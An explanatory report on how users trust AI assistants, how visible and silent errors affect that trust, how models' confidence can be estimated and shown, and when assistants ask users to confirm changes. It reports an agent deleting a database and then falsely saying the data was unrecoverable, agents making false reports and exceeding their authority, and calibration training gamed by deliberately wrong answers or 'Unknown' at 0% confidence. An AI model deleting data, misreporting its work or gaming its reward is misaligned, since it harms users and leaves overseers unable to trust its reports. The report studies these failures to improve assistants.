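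The language model was also more persuasive than a human adviser. Across all the conversations in Experiment 4, people ended up with GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65%. But the human advisers were other participants with no special knowledge of the subject, and their typical message was about a quarter as long as GPT-5's. The result might be quite different if the adviser were an expert, such as a physicist.

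#### What people said and what they did

Participants' ratings were often more cautious than their behavior. In Experiment 1, they followed the adviser that was always wrong 61% of the time on the last question, then rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7. In Experiment 2, participants who received no feedback correctly estimated that the adviser with the perfect record had made fewer mistakes than the others, but they didn't follow its advice more often.

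Participants also resisted some false claims without any feedback. On the early questions in Experiment 3, the adviser persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Resisting false claims did not make participants warier on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser is unreliable. People who rated their own expertise highly were no harder to persuade.

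#### Limits of the experiments

The researchers told the models which side to argue and allowed them to make false statements. An assistant that miscopies a liability cap has no such instruction and doesn't spend five minutes arguing for the new figure, so the experiments may overstate how persuasive an ordinary mistake is. But someone reading a work report usually has no prior opinion about clause 12, so the assistant doesn't need to persuade them.

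The first three experiments used students at one American university, and the fourth used adults recruited online. Nobody earned anything for being right, and each person had only five short conversations in one sitting. The comparison between people with and without feedback used only students. The feedback was also unusually good because it was immediate and never in doubt.

### When feedback comes late

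In real work, people may learn that something went wrong without learning which decision caused it. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this with 26 people who played six rounds of a naval battle game. Each player divided five aircraft between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. They made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes, with one AI adviser for defense and another for offense.

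The timing of the defense affected the score most. Players did best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, but the defense adviser tended to recommend sending several at once as soon as the enemy arrived. Many players noticed when a round went badly, but they responded by delaying their attack, which made comparatively little difference, instead of changing the defense.

Parakh and Feigh interpret this as misplaced blame. The evidence is indirect because it comes from what the players did, and someone might hold back aircraft after a defeat to be safe. The result is also tentative because there were only 26 players. But people have many chances to misplace blame for editing errors too. If the parties to a contract dispute its liability cap a year after signing, the supplier may blame the lawyer, the other side or whichever assistant worked on the contract last.

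### Losing and regaining trust

The best-known experiment on how trust recovers predates today's assistants. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) had people play a betting game with a simulated AI. For each of 60 questions, participants saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment, and then learned the result.

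One group saw only answers whose confidence scores were higher when the AI was right. A second group saw ten answers of this kind, then five wrong answers with 70% to 100% confidence, then 45 more like the first ten. Afterward, the second group bet an average of about 5 cents per question, compared with 7 cents for the first group. Other groups saw between one and nine confidently wrong answers.

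| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet, up to question 40 | Average bet, after question 40 | Correct judgments, after question 40 | Winnings after the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 207¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 88% | 188¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 82% | 193¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 90% | 158¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 86% | 147¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 84% | 118¢ |

A single error had no statistically significant effect on bets. Five errors clearly lowered bets, but more than five did not lower them further. By the end, people who had seen five errors could judge the AI's answers almost as well as those who had seen none, but they still bet less and so won less.

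The errors also reduced trust in the AI's answers on other subjects. When the AI was confidently wrong only about mathematics or only about trivia, bets on that subject fell by 0.94 cents and bets on the other fell by 0.53 cents. A user who catches an assistant breaking a spreadsheet formula might likewise start to doubt its spelling corrections.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the drop came from the AI's confidence, because no group saw five wrong answers in a row with low confidence. Those might have lowered bets nearly as much. A separate group saw five correct answers with low confidence, which did less damage. The bets are also an imperfect measure of trust in the AI, since someone could bet 10 cents that it was wrong. Recovery was slow only relative to the length of the game, which averaged 6.7 minutes per session.

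Jones and colleagues' first experiment supports the finding that trust falls. Among participants who disagreed with their adviser, the share it persuaded fell from 56% on the first question to 35% on the fourth, as they learned that it was always wrong. The experiment provides no evidence on whether trust recovers, because no adviser started badly and then gave a long run of right answers.

#### Experience outside the laboratory

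In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said hallucinations hadn't changed their trust, 20% reported a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss. Some in the last group had apparently never heard of hallucinations until the survey showed them an example, and one wrote that they now felt insecure about every answer AI had ever given them.

People who already expect errors have less trust to lose. One participant trusted the information completely when errors were acceptable, and "more like 70-80%" when it had to be correct. People reported these changes in attitude themselves, and Jones and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that their behavior changed to match.

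*Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) followed students who used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Right after first using it, 35 students trusted it more and 12 trusted it less. Extended use seems to have divided them, as trust had risen for 28, fallen for 26 and stayed the same for 17. By then, over a third of their explanations mentioned that Copilot needs a competent programmer.

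#### Apologies and repairs

AI assistants often apologize for their mistakes. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compared rote, empathic and explanatory apologies from a chatbot. Users generally preferred the explanatory one, though their preferences varied with the mistake and the person. Users may prefer an apology without trusting the chatbot again, and an explanation can be false. After the Replit agent deleted a database, it apologized in detail and then falsely said the data was unrecoverable.

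If an assistant apologizes for an error without correcting it, the user has to make the repair. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), which analyzed students' chat logs, concludes that students come back when the system repairs a disruption and leave when it doesn't. The study was not an experiment, so other differences between the conversations could explain some of this pattern. For an edited contract, the assistant would need to restore the $250,000 cap and show a diff, so that the user has a reason to trust the result even if they no longer trust the assistant.

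### What developers say about trust

The longest series of figures on trust in AI output comes from the annual survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The 2025 survey found that developers were using AI tools more but trusting them less (Stack Overflow, *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI*, 2025). The share who used the tools rose from 62% in 2024 to 79% in 2025 (Stack Overflow, *A look back before we look forward*, 2026). Over the same period, the share who trusted the accuracy of the output fell from 43% to 33% (The Decoder, *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*), and the share who distrusted it rose from 31% to 46% (The Letter Two, *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises*, 2025).

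Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) asked a different question, about how much people trust AI output as part of their workflow. The 14,304 people who replied chose among these answers:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
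| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The company combines the four answers that express some trust and reports that over 87% of respondents trust AI's output to some degree, "a huge increase from 31% last year." Much of this increase probably comes from the change in wording. A developer who trusts AI only for low-risk tasks counts toward the 87%, but could easily have said in 2025 that they did not trust its accuracy. The two surveys therefore can't show whether trust rose. General attitudes hardly changed, with 60% of developers positive about AI tools in 2025 and 62% in 2026.

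Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 73% of people who use coding assistants or agents do so every day. Our World in Data cautions that the question about use changed in 2026, and that the respondents may not represent all developers because frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey.

#### Why use can rise while trust falls

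A tool can be worth using even if its output is often wrong, provided that checking is cheap. Suppose a function takes 30 minutes to write by hand, while asking an assistant for it and checking the result takes 6. If the result is wrong, the developer writes the function by hand after all. Let p be the probability that the assistant gets it right. Using the assistant saves time on average when

6 + 30(1 − p) < 30, or p > 20%

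In a hypothetical example, a developer who expects half of an assistant's output to be wrong would still save nine minutes per function by using it. If assistants get faster or checking gets easier, an assistant can be right less often and still save time, so more people can sensibly use a tool they don't trust.

Frequent use gives people more chances to see errors, and later adopters may be more skeptical than early ones. Some people may feel they have no choice but to use AI tools. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, one of whom said, "If we do not use AI tools, we will be behind."

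The calculation depends on the check catching every error. Nearly half the developers in the 2026 survey assume something similar when they say they trust output they can easily verify. Trusting such output is reasonable when the errors are ones that show up when someone runs the code or reads the page.

### Silent and visible errors

Dissanayake and colleagues tested how well people catch errors that an automatic check misses. They had 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent, which sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed an automatic check, and sometimes defective code that passed it. Participants readily found the visible failures but often missed the defects that passed the check, while remaining highly confident. Many checked the code, but their checks were too general to expose the defect, and some saw evidence of it and misread it.

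The agent may not notice a silent error either. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) tested agents whose tools sometimes malfunctioned. When a tool failed openly, for example by timing out, the agents treated the result as a problem about 91% of the time. When it returned a plausible but wrong value, they did so in 58.8% of trials, but they also did so in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong. An agent that misses the error may build further work on the wrong value, which *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists among the effects of undetected failures.

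Users seem to be aware of the problem in general terms. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) described 23 kinds of failure to 73 experienced agent users. The kinds they considered most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. Users who had experienced a kind of failure thought it was easier to notice than other users did, but this may be misleading, because someone who didn't notice a failure can't report having experienced it.

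#### What this implies for edits

Together, these results suggest that a silent wrong edit may leave a user's trust too high, while a visible unwanted change lowers it. This is an inference, since none of these experiments measured trust after silent and visible errors in an edited document.

In the contract example, suppose the user notices the new wording in clause 9 but not the false liability cap in clause 12. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) calls such a case "mixed", because the user reacts to one failure and misses another. The user may trust the assistant less after seeing that it went beyond the request, even though the rewording is harmless. They don't know about the false cap, so they are in the same position as Jones and colleagues' participants who never saw the correct answers. Their trust then depends on how visible the assistant's errors are, and only loosely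 on how much harm those errors do.

If that is right, users would trust an assistant more after an update that stopped it from rewording clauses, even if the assistant was still just as likely to change figures and so not much safer.

Some direct evidence supports the part of the inference about visible errors. Mittal and colleagues cite work by Pochampally and colleagues on "delegation regret", which found that users often regretted handing over a task when the agent exceeded its authority, even if they rated the result a success. In the sessions Yang and colleagues studied, users whose agents had made false reports also expressed more dissatisfaction, though other problems in those sessions may have contributed.

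A visible error can also help by making users more careful. One of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said that an invented citation "snapped me out of it" and was a reminder to check things. Similarly, a user who notices an odd phrase in clause 9 might go on to check clause 12. The researchers could not tell from the interviews whether this alertness lasts. The user also has to recognize the change as an error, which won't happen if they like the new wording or assume a colleague wrote it.

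Users can get some of the missing feedback by picking a few finished jobs at random and comparing every change with the original. If they check only when something looks wrong, they mostly find errors that were already visible and overestimate the quality of the rest.

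## Telling users how sure the assistant is

Jones and colleagues found that people who never saw the correct answers relied on a consistently wrong adviser about as much as on a reliable one. A warning at the moment of the edit might help such users, but only if it picks out work that is more likely than the rest to be wrong and gets users to check that work without rejecting what is right. Researchers have had more success with the first task than with the second.

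### Getting an estimate worth showing

The main methods differ in how much access to the model they need, and in how many past tasks with known outcomes.

| Method | What it uses | Access needed | Past tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | The model's own statement | Ordinary use | None, except to test the number |
| Sampling | Agreement between repeated attempts | Ordinary use, at several times the cost | None, except to test the number |
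| Scoring the whole run | The probability of each token the model wrote | Token probabilities | A few hundred |
| Reading activations | Numbers inside the model as it works | The model's internals | About 200 to 1,000 |
| Training for calibration | A reward for accurate confidence | The ability to train the model | About 1,000 to 20,000 examples |

#### Asking the model

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) gives a typical prompt. After the model has answered, it receives a separate request for a whole number from 0 to 100 "based on how likely your answer is to be correct", with no other output allowed. Anyone can do this, but the main problem, according to the paper, is that the reported number tracks commitment more than correctness.

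Models also tend to report high confidence. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models reported an average confidence of 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, asked agents how sure they were of their answers to hard science questions. The agents' stated confidence differed from their actual success rate by 45 percentage points on average (an ECE of 0.454) and ranked successes above failures only a little better than guessing (an AUROC of 0.593).

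#### Sampling several answers

If a model gives the same answer every time, it is more likely to be right than if its answers vary. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) applies this idea to each claim in an answer:

1. Split the answer into separate assertions.
2. Have the model answer the same question several more times.
3. Have a language model compare each assertion with each of the other answers, and use the level of agreement as the confidence.
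4. Convert the confidence into a phrase, using research on what people take 35 expressions, from "impossible" to "definite", to mean.

Goto and colleagues compared repeated attempts at correcting grammar and dropped the inconsistent corrections. An assistant could use the same method to flag doubtful edits rather than drop them. If it edits five fresh copies of a contract and changes clause 7 in all five but clause 15 in only two, it should warn the user about the change to clause 15. This kind of sampling is especially useful for showing which changes are doubtful, because most of the other methods give one number for the whole job.

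Like voting, this takes more computation and misses any mistake the model makes every time. An agent that sends messages or alters a live database also can't safely repeat its work.

#### Scoring the whole run

A model calculates a probability for every token it writes. A run of low probabilities means that it had other plausible ways to continue, which can be a sign of trouble. Zhang and colleagues' method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration, uses these probabilities from the whole course of an agent's work:

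1. Record the probability of each token in every step.
2. Summarize the record in 48 measurements, such as how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, and how the first and last steps look.
3. Take past runs with known outcomes, and fit a formula (logistic regression) that turns a weighted sum of the measurements into a chance of success.
4. Apply the formula to new runs.

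On the hard science questions, this reduced the ECE from 0.454 to 0.102 and raised the AUROC to 0.706. Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a formula fitted on one kind of task worked on another. The last two columns show the results for a formula fitted directly on the new kind of task.

| Fitted on | Tested on | ECE | AUROC | ECE, fitted directly | AUROC, fitted directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
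| Simple factual questions (SimpleQA) | Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 0.070 | 0.732 | 0.082 | 0.729 |
| Simple factual questions (SimpleQA) | Hard science questions (GPQA) | 0.304 | 0.629 | 0.102 | 0.706 |
| Multiple-choice reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | Very hard expert questions (HLE) | 0.504 | 0.645 | 0.031 | 0.644 |
| Seven benchmarks together | Tasks that require planning and tools (GAIA) | 0.118 | 0.647 | 0.142 | 0.686 |

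On the expert questions, the formula ranked the runs as well as one fitted directly, but its percentages were off by 50 points on average, so its discrimination transferred and its calibration did not. A team would have lost nothing by using it only to decide which runs to review first, but a user who took the percentage literally would have been badly misled.

Fitting the formula on seven benchmarks gave the best calibration on GAIA, but the Brier score was still 0.245, barely better than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time. None of the eight benchmarks tests document editing, so anyone who wants to show these percentages next to edits would need to fit the formula on edits.

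#### Reading internal activations

A model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, can carry information about success that doesn't appear in the words or their probabilities. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) tested this in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* with three small coding models on tasks in Bash (the command line), SQL (database queries) and Python.

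Their more successful method averages the activations from the model's last layer at the end of each action in a run, such as a command, except the final "submit" action. It then compresses the average to 64 numbers and fits a logistic regression to past successes and failures. With Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, the AUROC was 0.81 for Bash, 0.84 for SQL and 0.71 for Python. Zhang and colleagues' method scored 0.74, 0.74 and 0.66 on the same runs.

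A second method measures how the activations change from step to step. For each of the nine combinations of model and task, one of the two methods had the best AUROC, but neither was best for all nine. With DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on Bash, for example, the first method scored 0.65, below the 0.70 from token probabilities.

Here too, a formula based only on average token probability was well calibrated but discriminated poorly. With the same DeepSeek model on Python, it had an ECE of 0.002 but an AUROC of 0.52, which is close to chance.

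Mammen and colleagues estimate that reading the activations would add less than 0.05 milliseconds per action, so the obstacle is access rather than speed. Users of a commercial assistant can't see its activations, though its developer can. Each formula was fitted and tested on the same kind of task, so nobody knows whether one fitted on SQL would work on Python, let alone on contracts. The tested version also averages over the whole run, so its scores don't show how early it could warn a user.

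### Training a model to report its confidence honestly

If a training reward depends only on whether the answer is right, the model has no reason to report its confidence accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty for inaccurate confidence. Let z be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let q be the confidence the model states, from 0 to 1. The reward is

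R = z − (q − z)²

Suppose the answer has a probability p of being right. The model then earns 1 − (1 − q)² with probability p and −q² with probability 1 − p, so its average reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is the penalty for misreporting. It is zero only when the stated chance of being right, q, equals the real chance, p, so the model scores best by reporting p. A model with a 35% chance of being right scores 0.1225 on average if it reports 35%, and −0.0219 if it reports 73%. A model that reports accurately scores p² on average, which rises with p, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

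Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which were missing. They compared this model with the same model trained only to answer correctly.

| | Rewarded for accuracy only | Rewarded for accuracy and calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, familiar task | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| ECE, familiar task | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| AUROC, familiar task | 0.50 | 0.69 |
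| Accuracy, six new datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| ECE, six new datasets | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| AUROC, six new datasets | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The ability to tell right answers from wrong ones carried over almost completely to new questions, but the confidence percentages were much less accurate there. Prompting was a poor substitute for training. Asking the model trained only for accuracy to analyze its uncertainty first lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) on the familiar task only from 0.37 to 0.34.

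#### Rewards that a model can game

The reward for being right is essential. Without it, a model that honestly reports its probability p of being right earns −p(1 − p) on average, which is highest when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. The model can then get a perfect score on a hard question by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed that this happens in practice in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. A small Qwen model answered 95.4% of easy math problems correctly when trained only to be right, but 0.03% when trained only on the penalty.

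Doubling the penalty while keeping the reward for being right caused a subtler failure, in which some models answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. A model that has probability p of being right, and reports it honestly, scores p(2p − 1) on average. This is negative when p is below 50%, so giving up scores higher. In one question set, accuracy fell from 62.7% to 53.0% on easy questions and from 21.0% to 9.6% on hard ones. A developer who rewards an editing assistant for calibration should therefore check that it still attempts difficult edits.

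A model can be hard to train even with a sound reward. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that improving accuracy and reducing calibration error conflict during training. This is compatible with the formula above, which describes the best final behavior, not how training reaches it. When they separated the two goals, they reported good calibration without a loss of accuracy on math and code. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that training can reward a confidence level only after the model has tried it. A model that always states 95% confidence may be slow to learn that 35% would score better.

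#### Confidence during a long task

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained an agent to state its confidence at every step and scored each stated confidence against the final outcome, because an agent can take a sensible step and still fail the task. The agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B, succeeded at about 20% of its tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation.

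Training cut the ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. Hathidara acknowledges that much of this improvement came from the agent learning that most attempts fail. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. A better test is how often the agent succeeded when it was most confident. Of the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, 49% belonged to successful attempts before training, and 56% to 66% did afterward.

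The agent had mainly learned which tasks it would fail. It was no better than before at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, although a second experiment in another text game found some improvement in the first few steps. Knowing which tasks it is likely to fail would let an editing assistant warn that reorganizing a contract is risky, but the user would still have to check whether a particular reorganization went wrong. The second experiment trained the agent again from scratch, so it shows that the method works in another game, but not that a trained agent can move between games.

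### What users do with stated doubt

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment with 404 people that shaped later work on wording. When the AI expressed uncertainty in its answers to medical questions, people relied less on wrong answers and answered more accurately themselves, particularly if the AI used first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...". *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports that an impersonal phrase, "there is an uncertainty, but...", was less effective.

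Hedging does not always help people choose which answers to accept. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes another experiment, in which hedging made people accept fewer answers but did not make their choices more accurate, presumably because they rejected right answers along with wrong ones.

#### Wording and length

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to read an AI's explanation of its answer and estimate the chance that the answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini. With ordinary explanations, people's estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance, while the models' internal probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78. Those probabilities contained information about the models' errors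 that the explanations didn't convey.

In a second set of experiments, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People were more confident in an answer when its wording was more confident. They were also more confident after a long explanation than a short one, and least confident after a bare statement of about nine words. Longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, a difference that could easily be chance. A long, detailed work report may therefore make an edit seem more reliable than it is.

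Steyvers and colleagues also looked at what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence, by keeping only the responses where the two happened to match. People's estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the questions did not become more accurate, because most of them lacked the knowledge to do better. When they overrode the AI, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI would have been right 39%. A warning about clause 15 likewise helps only a user who can find out what clause 15 should say.

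#### Where to show the doubt

Villavicencio and colleagues showed 192 people the same AI answers to eight difficult medical questions, presented in one of four ways assigned at random. Four of the eight answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding.

| Doubt shown as | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
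| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| One score for the answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| A score for each reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Shading on uncertain words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

(The paper also contains a second set of agreement figures, which differ by up to about five points but show much the same pattern.)

A good display would make users agree more often with right answers and less often with wrong ones, but none did both. Shading significantly increased agreement overall, by about six points for right and wrong answers alike, perhaps because when only a few words are shaded, the rest seem to have been checked. The single score lowered agreement with right answers and raised it with wrong ones, but neither that change nor any difference in accuracy was statistically significant.

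Scores for each step had a different drawback. People who saw them searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% for people who saw no scores, and followed fewer links. They seem to have relied on the scores instead of checking. Villavicencio and colleagues calculated each kind of score differently, and the model was often overconfident, so better estimates might have helped more.

Results for code are somewhat more encouraging. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which highlighting the code that a programmer was likely to need to edit helped people finish faster. In another it cites, highlighting uncertain text reduced overreliance but made people reject more correct answers. Unlike highlighting likely edits, which shows programmers where to act, marking uncertainty leaves readers to work out what to do.

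#### Numbers or words

People disagree about what a confidence percentage measures, even though it looks precise. Some of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed took it as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the AI had already checked: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Words such as "very confident" are easier to understand, but people differ widely in what they mean by them.

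Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people answers to gardening, math or medical questions with different signals of reliability, including labels, percentages, sources and cautious language. Confidence and source signals had small effects on people's impressions, and these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. The experiment measured impressions such as trust and perceived accuracy, so it can't show which signals lead people to rely on correct answers.

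Neither numbers nor words are clearly better for stating confidence. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites work showing that an AI's observed accuracy affects acceptance more than its stated confidence does. A past record, such as "you reversed 6 of the last 40 changes like this one", might therefore be more useful than either. It is harder to misinterpret, though it misses errors the user never noticed.

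### Stating doubt about an edit

Suppose a user asks an assistant to change the payment period in the services contract from 30 days to 45 wherever it appears. In this constructed example, the assistant reports:

> I've updated the payment period throughout the contract. Everything is now consistent and ready to sign.

A more useful report would be:

> Could you check clause 15? I changed its 30 days to 45, but I'm not sure it is a payment period. It may be the time allowed for disputing an invoice. I made the same change in clause 7, which clearly refers to payment. Both changes are in the saved file. I haven't opened Schedule 2, which may still give the old period, so I can't yet say that the payment terms are consistent.

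The assistant expresses doubt about one change and explains why, so the user knows what to look up. A general warning that AI can make mistakes would apply equally to clauses 7 and 15. The assistant doesn't hedge the change to clause 7 because the text supports it, and an unnecessary hedge might lead the user to undo a correct edit. The first-person wording is based on Kim and colleagues' results, though nobody appears to have tested it on edits.

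The sentence about Schedule 2 doesn't need a probability, because the assistant either opened the file or didn't, and software can confirm which from the log. Accurately stating what the assistant hasn't checked is often easier than accurately estimating how likely a mistake is.

The last sentence separates changing the file from solving the problem. An assistant could be 99% sure of the first and 40% sure of the second, so a user who reads "90% confident" can't tell which one it refers to. The agent that tried to fix missing database tables could have written that it had added calls to the routine that creates them but had not restarted the program to see whether the errors were gone. Both statements would have been true, and the user would have known from the second to restart the program and check for errors.

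The better report is much longer than the original, and length alone can inspire confidence. It helps to describe the doubtful change first and leave the routine ones to the diff. After a large edit, the assistant could describe only the changes that need a decision.

### Objections to stating doubt

Users may learn to ignore hedges if they see too many. Villavicencio and colleagues note that people often accept wrong answers despite the warnings that the major AI services display. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that when the AI was less certain, people were less confident in their decisions, but by less than half a point on a seven-point scale. Explaining the uncertainty changed neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI.

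Even a fairly good warning system can produce mostly false alarms. In an invented example, an assistant makes 100 changes, five of them wrong, and flags four of the wrong ones and 19 of the 95 right ones. That corresponds to an AUROC of 0.80, close to the best results from reading activations. The user has 23 changes to check instead of 100, but only about one warning in six is justified. The assistant should therefore limit its warnings to changes where an error would be serious, such as the liability cap, and leave out minor ones such as commas.

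Another objection is that users prefer confident assistants, which gives companies a reason to avoid hedging. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* cites evidence that models tend to give helpful, decisive answers rather than express uncertainty. But the people Warren and colleagues interviewed objected more to unjustified confidence. They thought it was fair if an assistant expressed low confidence and then made an error, but one said of an error made with high confidence, "I'll be very mad. And I would probably not use AI again." These were eight people aged 16 to 29 reacting to imagined cases, so their answers don't settle what users would choose in practice. An assistant can also sound confident when it has good reason to, as in "I compared the two versions, and clause 7 is the only difference," which is reassuring and easy to verify.

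The hardest objection to answer is that a badly calibrated number can be worse than none. The formula that was 50 points off on expert questions had looked reliable on the tasks it was fitted on, and a user would have had no way to notice that it had become less accurate. The experiment with medical questions gives no reason to expect a benefit from showing a single score, though it doesn't prove that doing so causes harm. A developer should show a percentage only after testing it on the same kind of edit, with the same model and tools, and should retest it when any of these changes. Until then, the assistant can still identify the doubtful change and list what it did not check.

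## Asking the user to confirm changes

An assistant can flag only the changes it doubts, and it may not doubt a figure it has miscopied. A confirmation step requires the user to approve an action before the assistant takes it, however confident the assistant is. The step works only if the user notices what is wrong, which is hard when nearly every confirmation request is harmless.

### Six ways to involve the user

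An assistant can check with the user before it starts, while it works or after it has finished. The table shows what each kind of check could have caught in the services contract, where the assistant reworded clause 9 and lowered the liability cap in clause 12 without being asked.

| The assistant | What this catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Asks a clarifying question first | Gaps in the request, such as whether to correct every "Suplier" | Both extra changes, because the request was clear |
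| Shows a plan | A misunderstood task, or one that has grown too large | The new cap, because a plan to "correct clause 7" looks fine |
| Shows a diff before applying it | Every change to the text, including the cap | Anything the user skims over, and effects outside the file |
| Asks before each action | Unexpected kinds of action, such as sending an email | The cap, if the prompt says only "Edit the contract?" |
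| Asks only before risky actions | Deletions, payments and messages | Both extra changes, because editing a document looks routine |
| Acts, and makes undoing easy | Nothing by itself, but mistakes that the user notices cost less | The cap, if the user signs without looking |

Only the diff shows the user the $25,000 figure. The other steps catch other mistakes, so products often combine several. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that 15 of 21 agent products asked for approval during the work as of April 2026. They concluded that no existing method offers strong protection without demanding a lot from the user.

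### Questions and plans

An assistant may be unsure because a task is hard or because the request is vague, and a question to the user helps mainly with the second. A single confidence score mixes the two. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, therefore had models rate them separately. Before each action, the model rated how vague the request was:

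- 0 if the request had only one correct interpretation
- 0.5 if it left open at least one detail on which the user probably had a preference
- 1 if critical details were missing

The model had to ask at 0.5 or above. Matsnev tested this on online shopping and a text-based household simulation, after removing details from half the requests. For example, "Put a mug on the desk" might become "put a mug somewhere".

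| Model | Shopping: vague requests it asked about | Shopping: questions it needed to ask | Household: vague requests it asked about | Household: questions it needed to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 10.5% | 26.7% | 48.4% | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 70.0% | 54.7% | 92.9% | 59.1% |
| GLM-4.7 | 82.9% | 69.4% | 60.9% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 51.1% | 50.0% | 74.2% | 56.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 25.5% | 24.5% | 72.9% | 71.4% |

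If a model asked at random, about half its questions would be necessary, so several of these results are poor. Some of the shopping requests that Matsnev left intact may also have been a little vague, which would make the models look worse than they were. The separate rating still helped on the household tasks, where the average F1 score for these two measures was 73% higher than when models gave only a single confidence score.

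The extra rating may reduce task success. Across all the tasks in the study, average success fell from 28.6% with the single score to 27.0% with the extra rating, though a drop this small could be due to chance. Matsnev found that the models' reasoning sometimes focused on whether the request was vague, with little about the action.

Matsnev's scale suggests that an assistant should ask before editing when the request leaves open a detail that would change the result and the user probably has a preference about it. One question would have been enough for the developer who asked "could we paginate?" and got infinite scrolling. The assistant should first check whether the files contain the answer, and if the choice is easy to reverse, it can choose and tell the user what it chose. Claude Code rarely asked for clarification in Baumann and colleagues' data, so it could probably ask more questions,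 provided they are good ones.

A plan gives the user something more concrete to react to than a single command does. It concerns the goal, which the user knows better than anyone, while a command may mean little to them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to approve single actions. This difference doesn't prove that reviewing plans catches more mistakes, because people also reject plans to refine them or because they have changed their minds.

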